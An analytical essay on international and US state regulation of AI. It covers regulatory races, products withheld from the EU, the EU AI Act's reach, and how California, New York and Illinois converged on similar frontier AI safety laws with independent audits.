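The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful example of international harmonization. It committed governments to reducing and later eliminating production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

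The agreement dealt with several of the problems that hamper common rules. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a manufacturer gained less by moving to one. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and later a fund to help with the cost. The agreement can also be changed more quickly than Basel could. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already listed without each country ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so several times.

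Ozone depletion was also unusually well suited to a treaty. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost. Scientists could measure how much a given chemical damaged ozone. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no safe substitute that does the same job and no equally clear measure of harm.

Even this treaty had a serious side effect. Many manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The members did not agree to cut HFCs until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. The treaty has still helped the climate much more than it has hurt it, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too. But like the furniture standard, it led companies around the world to solve one problem with a substitute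 that caused another.

### One institution or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, draw a different lesson from HFCs. They blame the long delay on fragmentation, because separate treaties dealt with ozone and climate and no institution had the authority to resolve the conflict between them. They ask whether a single global institution should oversee a set of AI issues. Such centralization differs slightly from harmonization, since governments can copy each other's rules without creating an institution. But a common international rule usually needs a body to write and update it.

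They argue that the main advantage of a central institution is power. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Such power can also obstruct other goals. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions predate the WTO, and negotiators might hesitate to include them today. A single institution is also cheaper to take part in. When many bodies discuss the same subject, poorer countries and civil society groups can't afford to attend every meeting or hire enough experts.

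Central institutions, however, are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent, while the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce cuts of 38 percent among 125 parties. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, but it is plausible that more parties take longer to agree. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few countries and companies have much more expertise, and much more at stake, than the rest.

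They also worry that central institutions are brittle. Companies need to influence only one body, and if that body fails, so does everything that depends on it. An institution that survives but does little can block better efforts, so they warn that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They think governments can make institutions less brittle by scheduling regular renegotiations, letting rules expire unless members renew them, or adding new subjects in separate modules. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure applies the same idea. Having many institutions does not fully protect against corporate influence, because powerful companies can afford to send people to all of them.

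The hardest choice is how much an agreement should demand, because demanding more means losing some countries. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later withdrew. Judging by the Montreal Protocol, money and extra time for poorer members can ease the trade-off, at least when the costs are manageable.

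For AI, Cihon and colleagues suggest that a "critical mass" of important countries might agree on strict rules for a few subjects without waiting for everyone else. This would suit frontier AI fairly well, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. But Cihon and colleagues expect the states that lead in AI to be among the most reluctant to accept international rules, and an agreement on frontier safety that left out either country would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

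## How AI companies and governments have responded to differing rules

Carruthers and Lamoreaux argue that a regulatory race requires firms to move because of rules and governments to adjust their rules to influence those moves. Both conditions can be checked against the short record of AI regulation. Companies facing a strict rule can do several things besides move, and each leaves the stricter government with a different amount of control.

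| Response | What the company does | What the stricter government can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Relocating | Moves its offices, staff or tests | Whatever the company still sells there |
| Training elsewhere | Keeps its offices but trains its models under another country's law | The finished model, if the law covers it |
| Withholding | Does not offer the product there, or offers it late | Very little, though harm can still arrive from abroad |
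| Supplying across a border | Offers the product from abroad, over the internet or as a download | Only suppliers and users that it can identify and penalize |

### Self-driving cars in California and Arizona

The clearest case of relocation is Uber's move of its self-driving cars from California to Arizona. In December 2016 Uber began testing the cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*, Uber argued that the permit was only for cars that could drive without a person monitoring them. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) reported that California disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations, and that Uber had planned to run 16 of them. Kokalitcheva's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to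 This State* (2016) reported that the cars were on trucks to Arizona a day after the shutdown. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ended a statement with "California may not want you, but we do," according to The Drive.

Arizona placed few requirements on Uber's self-driving car tests. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 executive order required only that someone be able to direct the car if necessary, from inside it or elsewhere, and it let developers test without applying first. The order also set up an oversight committee. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the committee met twice, concluded that many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety, and collected no safety data from the companies.

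On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking and, a few months earlier, had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was looking away from the road, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, the victim's own impairment and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing.

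Opponents of regulatory diversity fear cases like this one, in which a company moved a dangerous activity to a state with weaker rules and someone died there. It's less clear that California's rules would have saved her. California required a trained operator to actively monitor the car, but Uber's operator had been trained and was supposed to be watching. Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania had no guidance yet, so the same accident could have happened there. California's requirement that companies report crashes is a more convincing difference. Uber's cars in Tempe had been in several crashes before the fatal one, so California's regulators would at least have had a chance to notice a pattern.

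Uber's move was also unusual. By January 2019 California had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car, so strict rules had not driven the industry away. Uber itself obtained a California permit in March 2017, about three months after it left, though it kept a large fleet in Arizona. California kept its permit requirement after Uber's departure. In April 2018 it began to allow testing without an operator, but under stricter conditions, including continuous remote monitoring.

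States responded differently to the crash. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that it had significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance, which recommended a second person in the car, or extra training, for tests above 25 miles per hour. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its general requirements by the time of the NTSB's 2019 report. Comparing the rules of dozens of states could have made their differences useful, but the investigators noted that no comprehensive study had examined which rules improved safety.

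Waymo did the opposite in November 2026, responding to a California order by pausing driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on 5 November and that another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The order applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but the pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had also paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May.

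This resembles the Brussels effect, but the usual explanation, that companies want to avoid making separate versions of a product, does not fit. Waymo could have left freeway driving switched on in Phoenix without making a separate version of its car. It probably switched it off because the order had made a fault public. Cars running similar software could make the same mistake in an Arizona construction zone, and a crash there after California's warning would have been very damaging. Uber, by contrast, disputed that the permit applied to it at all, and it was running tests rather than selling an established service.

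Residents of Arizona, Florida and Texas therefore benefited from a Californian decision, or were harmed by it if it was mistaken. Waymo said that no one had been hurt in the recent incidents, and that across 270 million driverless miles its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If its freeway driving is as safe as that, the pause may have put some passengers into more dangerous cars. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by older versions are weaker evidence of how safe the current one is. Outside California, the pause was voluntary, and Waymo could end it without asking California's regulators.

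### AI products withheld from the EU

In Europe, AI companies have withheld products more often than they have relocated. The table gives examples, mostly from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, Euronews (2025), GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* and Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

| Product | Release in the United States | Release in the EU |
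|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 2023 | 18 months later |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, web version | March 2024 | 71 days later |
| Google's AI Overviews in search results | May 2024 | About nine months later, in eight member states |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | Late February 2025 |
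| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Left out of the initial release |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | With iOS 27, in 2026 | No date set as of June 2026 |

A list like this exaggerates the problem, because products that arrive on time rarely make the news. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, published a more systematic count in June 2026. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11 percent of the releases (about 41) came late or not at all in the EU, and 7 percent (about 26) in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 percent in the EU.

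GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Nine others had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Where regulation was the main cause, it was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months covered by the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so this finding is weak evidence of how developers will respond to a safety law.

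The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, companies would have faced different rules in practice even if the laws had been worded identically. Much of the burden of differing regulation may also come from uncertainty, which a government can reduce without lowering its standards. Delays became less common over time, and there were none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

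Companies may also exaggerate the legal obstacle. The think tank CEPA reports that many European policymakers believe companies delay products on purpose to undermine the rules. In 2024, Apple and Meta both withheld AI products from the EU without having to prove that they could not comply. The EU's competition regulator called Apple's decision to hold back its AI features a "stunning open declaration" of anticompetitive behavior, according to 9to5Mac. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation for its decision not to release a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text.

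Apple delayed Siri AI in the EU in 2026 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open up to rivals. Apple says the European Commission wanted other companies' assistants to have the same deep access to a phone as Siri AI from launch, which would let a hijacked assistant read messages or make purchases. Apple proposed adding a protective layer over 18 months, and says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal. The security risk is real, but Apple also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, so it is hard to judge how far the law is to blame. Apple still plans to offer Siri AI to European users on Macs, so it evidently finds it practical to vary features by region, which weakens the Brussels effect.

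Withholding a risky product keeps it from local users but doesn't prevent harm it enables elsewhere. It also puts pressure on governments to loosen their rules, since voters and businesses notice a missing product more readily than an accident that didn't happen.

### Training in one country and supplying another

A company can also keep its offices in one country and train its models in another. In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued the London company Stability AI in the English High Court, claiming that it had infringed Getty's copyright by training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped this claim during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It still claimed that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by making the trained model available there. The court rejected that claim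 in November 2025 because the model did not store copies of the photographs, but later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

Under that ruling, British copyright law did not apply to the training abroad or to the finished model, even though the developer was based in London. Developers commonly rent computers abroad, and nothing suggests that Stability did so to escape British law, but the gap exists regardless of motive. A safety law that covered only training within a country's borders would have the same gap, while a market-access rule would not.

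Even a law on offering models is hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American companies large and small are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

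No company relocated in this case, and the users seem to have chosen the models for their price and quality, not to avoid safety rules. But they still got models built under another country's rules. Those rules may not help much, because China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not models that an American company downloads and runs itself. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese open models perform close to the frontier and have weaker safeguards. It argues that restraint by developers of closed models works only until open models catch up. A strict rule on domestic developers therefore loses much of its value if local users can download an equally capable foreign model without the safeguards, unless the government also regulates the users or the websites that host the model.

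### What the EU's AI Act reaches and what it may miss

The EU's AI Act handles models trained abroad better than British copyright law did, because its duties depend on where a provider offers a model, not where the provider trained it. A provider outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it before offering a general-purpose model there, which gives the Commission someone to contact. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Swire's objection that market-access rules control products but not how companies make them is therefore only partly true of the AI Act.

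The Act relies on providers to carry out many of its measures themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that, for open-weight models, the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to users, because a developer can't easily monitor a model once others are running it. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that about a third of the expected summaries had not appeared. It also found that many of the others left out basic facts, such as which version of a large web dataset the provider had used. A missing summary is not dangerous in itself, but it is much easier to check for than safety testing inside a foreign laboratory.

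A larger gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The Act's recitals exempt a provider's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers could read this as covering a powerful model used internally in Paris. The Act probably does not cover a model that a San Francisco developer uses only there, because it applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market. It also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, as well as military and national security uses.

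This gap matters more as developers hold back their most capable systems. GovAI notes that in early 2026 companies gave several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organizations. If none of those organizations is in the EU, the Commission may have no authority over the model. A company could therefore sell Europeans a model that meets every requirement while using a more dangerous one internally to write code or design its next system.

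### Threats to leave

No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or its training because of an AI safety law. The best-known threat came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. A few days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several European cities. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a warning from Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the US government that American developers might have to move overseas. Anthropic was worried about energy supply rather than safety rules.

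This absence of moves is only modest evidence that safety laws don't drive developers away. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and the main duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. These laws also mostly require developers to publish and follow their own plans, which costs far less than moving a laboratory, and a developer that left California would still have to comply to sell there. A law that forced developers to stop training a promising model would be a much harder test. Some moves could also go unnoticed, since a developer could run a risky experiment in a foreign data center without telling anyone.

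AI companies can relocate when they have a strong enough reason. The startup behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, reportedly because US restrictions on investment and chips made it hard to grow from China. Few companies have relocated over AI laws so far, but this may be more because the laws are weak than because companies can't move.

The threat that companies will leave a market can also affect policy even if no one carries it out. The British government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill a year later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, sets out the case for caution. If Britain required something that companies did not already do elsewhere, they might leave its market, and its citizens would lose the technology while global risks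 hardly changed. This argument is stronger for a medium-sized market like Britain than for the EU, and stronger still if the US government treats foreign rules on American models as overreach. A similar fear held back child labor laws in the northern states. The study still recommends regulation, but with British rules that match what companies have already promised and what the EU requires, so that compliance costs little extra.

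### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Governments may also relax rules because they fear losing a technological race, whether or not any company might move. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a nation must give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. He argues that when rival nations all act on this idea, the result is "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country's attempt to gain an advantage leaves all of them less safe.

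Abiri thinks the sacrifice makes sense only on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them. The first is that deregulation can produce a lasting lead. He cites the performance gap between US and Chinese systems, which fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and argues that it isn't worth giving up permanent safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. The second is that regulation slows innovation significantly. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and that strict environmental standards helped create companies such as Tesla and BYD. The third is that being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. He argues that it makes the country less secure, because deregulation makes it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation, for small groups to make biological weapons, and for developers to deploy systems they can't control.

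The security argument seems the strongest because it depends least on how fast rivals catch up. The figures on the performance gap can support the opposite conclusion. If two countries are only 2 percent apart, a rule that delays one by a few months could make it lose the lead, so a government that cares a great deal about being first has more reason to worry about delay. The car industry examples are also a weak guide to rules that might require a developer to hold back its best product.

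Abiri shows that politicians and companies often use the race with China as an argument against regulation, but not that this argument caused a particular decision, or that countries have been relaxing their rules in response to one another, as the paper's title implies. He acknowledges that the evidence on China is more circumstantial because its policy debates are closed to outsiders. Looking at what each government changed and when helps in judging how much foreign competition mattered.

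### Why the United States relaxed its rules

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to review and undo measures taken under Biden's order and calling for a plan to secure American dominance in AI. The White House said Biden's "onerous" requirements would threaten the country's technological leadership.

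The change of government explains the timing better than foreign competition, which was the official reason. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, partly because it objected to the repealed order's politics. No rival had just relaxed its own rules. The EU had adopted the AI Act the year before, and its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Lancieri and colleagues interpret the new order as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States, but most of the leading developers were already there.

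Lobbying is easier to see in the later attempts to override state AI laws. In March 2025, Abiri notes, Google asked for federal law to displace state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI complained that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine American leadership. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but Trump pursued the same aim in a December 2025 order. The companies made their submissions after the January repeal, so these can't have caused it, but they could have influenced the attempts to override state laws.

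Lobbying and foreign competition overlap as causes, because companies use foreign competition as an argument when they lobby. A legislator who accepts the argument may sincerely want to beat China and also do exactly what a company asked. The argument failed almost completely in the Senate, which suggests that it is less persuasive when accepting it would take power away from the legislators' own states.

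### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU delayed parts of its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, had been due to start on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

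When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies would need were late and that some member states had not set up the necessary authorities. It also described the proposal as part of a wider effort to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. The first reason would apply even if the EU had no rivals, since companies can't easily comply with requirements that aren't fully defined. The original proposal supports that reason, because it would have started the duties once standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates applying only if these took too long.

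The timing suggests that political pressure mattered too. In July 2025, when the standards were already late, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. Political pressure grew over the following months. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written the EU's main report on competitiveness, called for a pause, and Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital rules he disliked. The late standards may have justified the delay and also provided a convenient explanation for it.

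The EU's decision to postpone high-risk duties is harder to explain as a race for frontier developers. Those duties fall on a wide range of businesses, many of them European, that build or use AI for purposes such as hiring, lending and medicine. If the EU had wanted to attract or keep OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have postponed the duties on general-purpose models first. Instead, the Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose duties began on schedule. The Commission was already interested in competition by then, having published *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), a summary of advice from more than 100 experts, two weeks earlier.

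Another part of the Digital Omnibus, which would make EU data rules easier for AI developers to work with, may be the best European evidence for Carruthers and Lamoreaux's second condition. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the European Parliament was considering the proposal. Data protection law was the main cause of the delays that GovAI counted, so companies held back products because of a rule and the Commission then proposed to loosen it. That fits a race, but the rules were also unclear, and a government could reasonably fix them for that reason alone.

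### China's softened rules

In April 2023 China published draft rules on generative AI, and in July it issued a milder final version. According to Abiri, the government dropped proposals to license every service before launch and to require that output be true and accurate. It kept security assessments, algorithm registration and controls on political content. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar cited by Abiri, argues that China regulates AI leniently to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

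China may have relaxed its rules to help its companies compete, since the government said openly that it wanted to support the industry. But no language model could reliably meet the accuracy requirement, so dropping it also corrected a mistake. China relaxed the rules that would have held up its companies most and kept those that protect the Communist Party's control of information, which suggests that competition changes the rules a government cares less about.

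### Where rules became stricter

Changes to AI rules since 2023 have been mixed, even within single laws. If competition reliably pushed rules downward, rules on frontier AI should have become weaker almost everywhere. The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. China has added labeling rules for synthetic content and brought AI into its national cybersecurity law. In the United States, Colorado repealed its broad AI law, but California, New York and Illinois adopted laws on frontier AI while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

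These cases weaken a simple version of the race theory, but they don't refute it, because governments might have tightened their rules further if they had no rivals. Some of the new rules also place little burden on frontier developers. A ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, does not slow the training of a more capable model, so passing one is weak evidence that a government would accept a real competitive disadvantage for safety.

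US export controls come closer to meeting that test. GovAI reports that in 2026 they led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and the limited-access version of Mythos, and suggests that American security policy may now restrict European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does. The US government accepted that the controls would hurt one of its own leading developers. Rivalry between countries can therefore lead governments to tighten rules as well as loosen them, at least when they think the danger lies in other people having the model. Rivalry gives governments a much less reliable reason to protect people from accidents that their own developers might cause.

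## What US states have learned from their AI laws

States passed AI laws despite federal opposition, so the country now has several sets of rules to compare. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this as support for Brandeis's view of states as laboratories, since they are trying different approaches to frontier AI. But a state can pass a new law, or copy a neighbor's, without finding out what the law does.

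### What would count as learning

A government learns from a state's law if its own rules differ, someone measures an outcome that the difference affects, and the government uses the result. For example, if auditors in Illinois find safety problems that AI developers had missed, and Ohio requires audits for that reason, Ohio has learned from Illinois. Copying the audit rule because it sounds sensible, or because a company lobbied for it, doesn't count as learning.

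The legal scholars Wiseman and Owen (2018) define a policy experiment more strictly in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, as one that tests a hypothesis, compares different policies, controls for other causes, collects and analyzes data, documents the results, and repeats the test with adjustments. They treat these criteria as matters of degree, so a fairly messy comparison can still count.

Wiseman and Owen argue that states rarely achieve much even by this generous standard. One reason is that states free-ride on each other's experiments, but even a state that goes first may teach its neighbors little. If its law differs from theirs in four or five ways, it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A neighbor may also copy a promising policy before anyone has enough data to know whether it works, and then the two states can no longer be compared to see its effect. States also differ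 in so many other respects that Wiseman and Owen liken them to a laboratory with fifty research animals, no two the same. Medical researchers deal with such differences by assigning treatments at random, but a federal system is meant to let states choose their own policies.

States also have weak incentives to collect data. The people who passed a law usually believe in it already, and money spent measuring its effects can't be spent carrying it out. Wiseman and Owen add that some politicians only want to know whether a policy is popular. Even states that do collect data may record different things, so nobody can combine the results.

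### How three states arrived at nearly the same law

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI was much stricter than the law it has now. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would also have placed duties on auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. Their report came out in June 2025, and Newsom signed the current law, SB 53, that September.

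The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a response to an "evidence dilemma": acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is supposed to produce evidence that later laws can use, so it comes closer than most to having learning as its purpose.

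New York's legislature took a different approach when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July that the act would bar developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. If New York and California had both kept to their plans, New York would have tested whether a state can make a developer hold back a dangerous model, and California would have tested whether disclosure is enough.

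That comparison disappeared before either law took effect. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, and that legislators won back only a handful of changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing a person familiar with the talks, reported that the ban on releasing risky models had been dropped by 11 December. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment the following March.

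Illinois followed in 2026. Its law also builds on California's text, with a reporting deadline and penalties that match New York's. It adds yearly audits and, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, gives employees who report dangers more protection than California does. The table shows how the main provisions changed.

| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, early versions of RAISE | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
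|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Required | Optional, as in California | Required every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with extra duties for large developers |
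| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | Higher than in the final law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York's final law |

In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's change of course a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". The name recalls the Brussels effect, although here New York's legislature itself adopted California's rule.

New York can't have been responding to the results of California's SB 53. That law took effect on 1 January 2026, about two weeks after Hochul signed a bill that she and the legislature had agreed to rewrite to resemble it. When Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in late May, SB 53 had been in force for five months and California had published no figures on incidents.

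Copying another state's AI law saves drafting time and spares developers from reconciling three sets of definitions. Political pressure gave New York's politicians another reason to copy. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that well-funded groups paid for online advertisements and text messages attacking the bill.

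Copying a law before anyone has tried it can also spread its defects. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of many state AI laws, gives the example of a 2025 California amendment that required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect because he thought it threatened users' privacy, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. This is a small case of states sharing an error even though each was free to write its own law.

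### The independent audit

The yearly audit is the most important remaining difference between the three laws, and it nearly disappeared too. California's expert group recommended outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement and lost it. CSIS attributes both removals to industry opposition.

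Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois bills on who should pay for a catastrophe. OpenAI's preferred bill, SB 3444, would have protected a developer from liability if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. By the end of May, both companies had endorsed SB 315 instead. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that a sudden change of heart by "a key voice in the debate" helped the bill.

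Most of the remaining opposition came from trade groups. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (Center for American Entrepreneurship, 2026) made the same complaint on behalf of startups, although the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

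The objection has some force, since an auditor without a reliable method may give the public false confidence. But auditors have little reason to develop methods while nobody has to hire them, so waiting for the profession to mature could take a long time. Illinois compromised by moving the start date from 2027 to 2028. The X Radio reported that other amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit had to include and how it would protect company secrets, after Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns.

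The resulting audit is fairly modest. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer must hire a competent outside firm in which it has no financial interest, and can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and may also redact the copy it sends to the state.

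Each developer writes its own safety framework, so the audit mostly checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The NYU Stern Center notes that some existing frameworks use phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can test. A developer that wants a clean report could make its framework vaguer. This seems one of the likelier ways for audits to fail, and Illinois could watch for it by comparing the frameworks that developers publish before 2028 with those they publish afterwards.

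Other states have since begun to build some of what the trade groups said was missing. In September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills on outside assessment of AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

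Illinois has created demand for auditors while California works on the standards they will need. This division of labor is useful but unplanned. California was not reacting to results from Illinois, because lawmakers introduced both California bills in 2025 and no auditor will begin work under the Illinois requirement until 2028.

### "Reverse federalism"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this convergence "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He means that states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. In Lehane's account, California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification.

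Lehane argues that a patchwork of different laws would be hard to enforce and would take money and staff away from safety. He asks states to limit themselves to a documented safety framework, incident reports and audits, and warns them against "policy creep". He still wants states to experiment on other subjects, such as electricity, AI education and protecting young people. OpenAI is therefore asking states to stop experimenting with frontier safety before the results of the first experiments are known.

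OpenAI has an obvious interest in reverse federalism, which Gizmodo, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes as a state-by-state lobbying effort to make the rules as favorable as possible across the country. That may be right, but it does not fully explain why OpenAI endorsed the audits, which will cost it money and which most of the industry's trade groups opposed. OpenAI may have expected some audit rule to pass eventually and preferred a mild one that other states could copy, and it may also have thought audits were a good idea.

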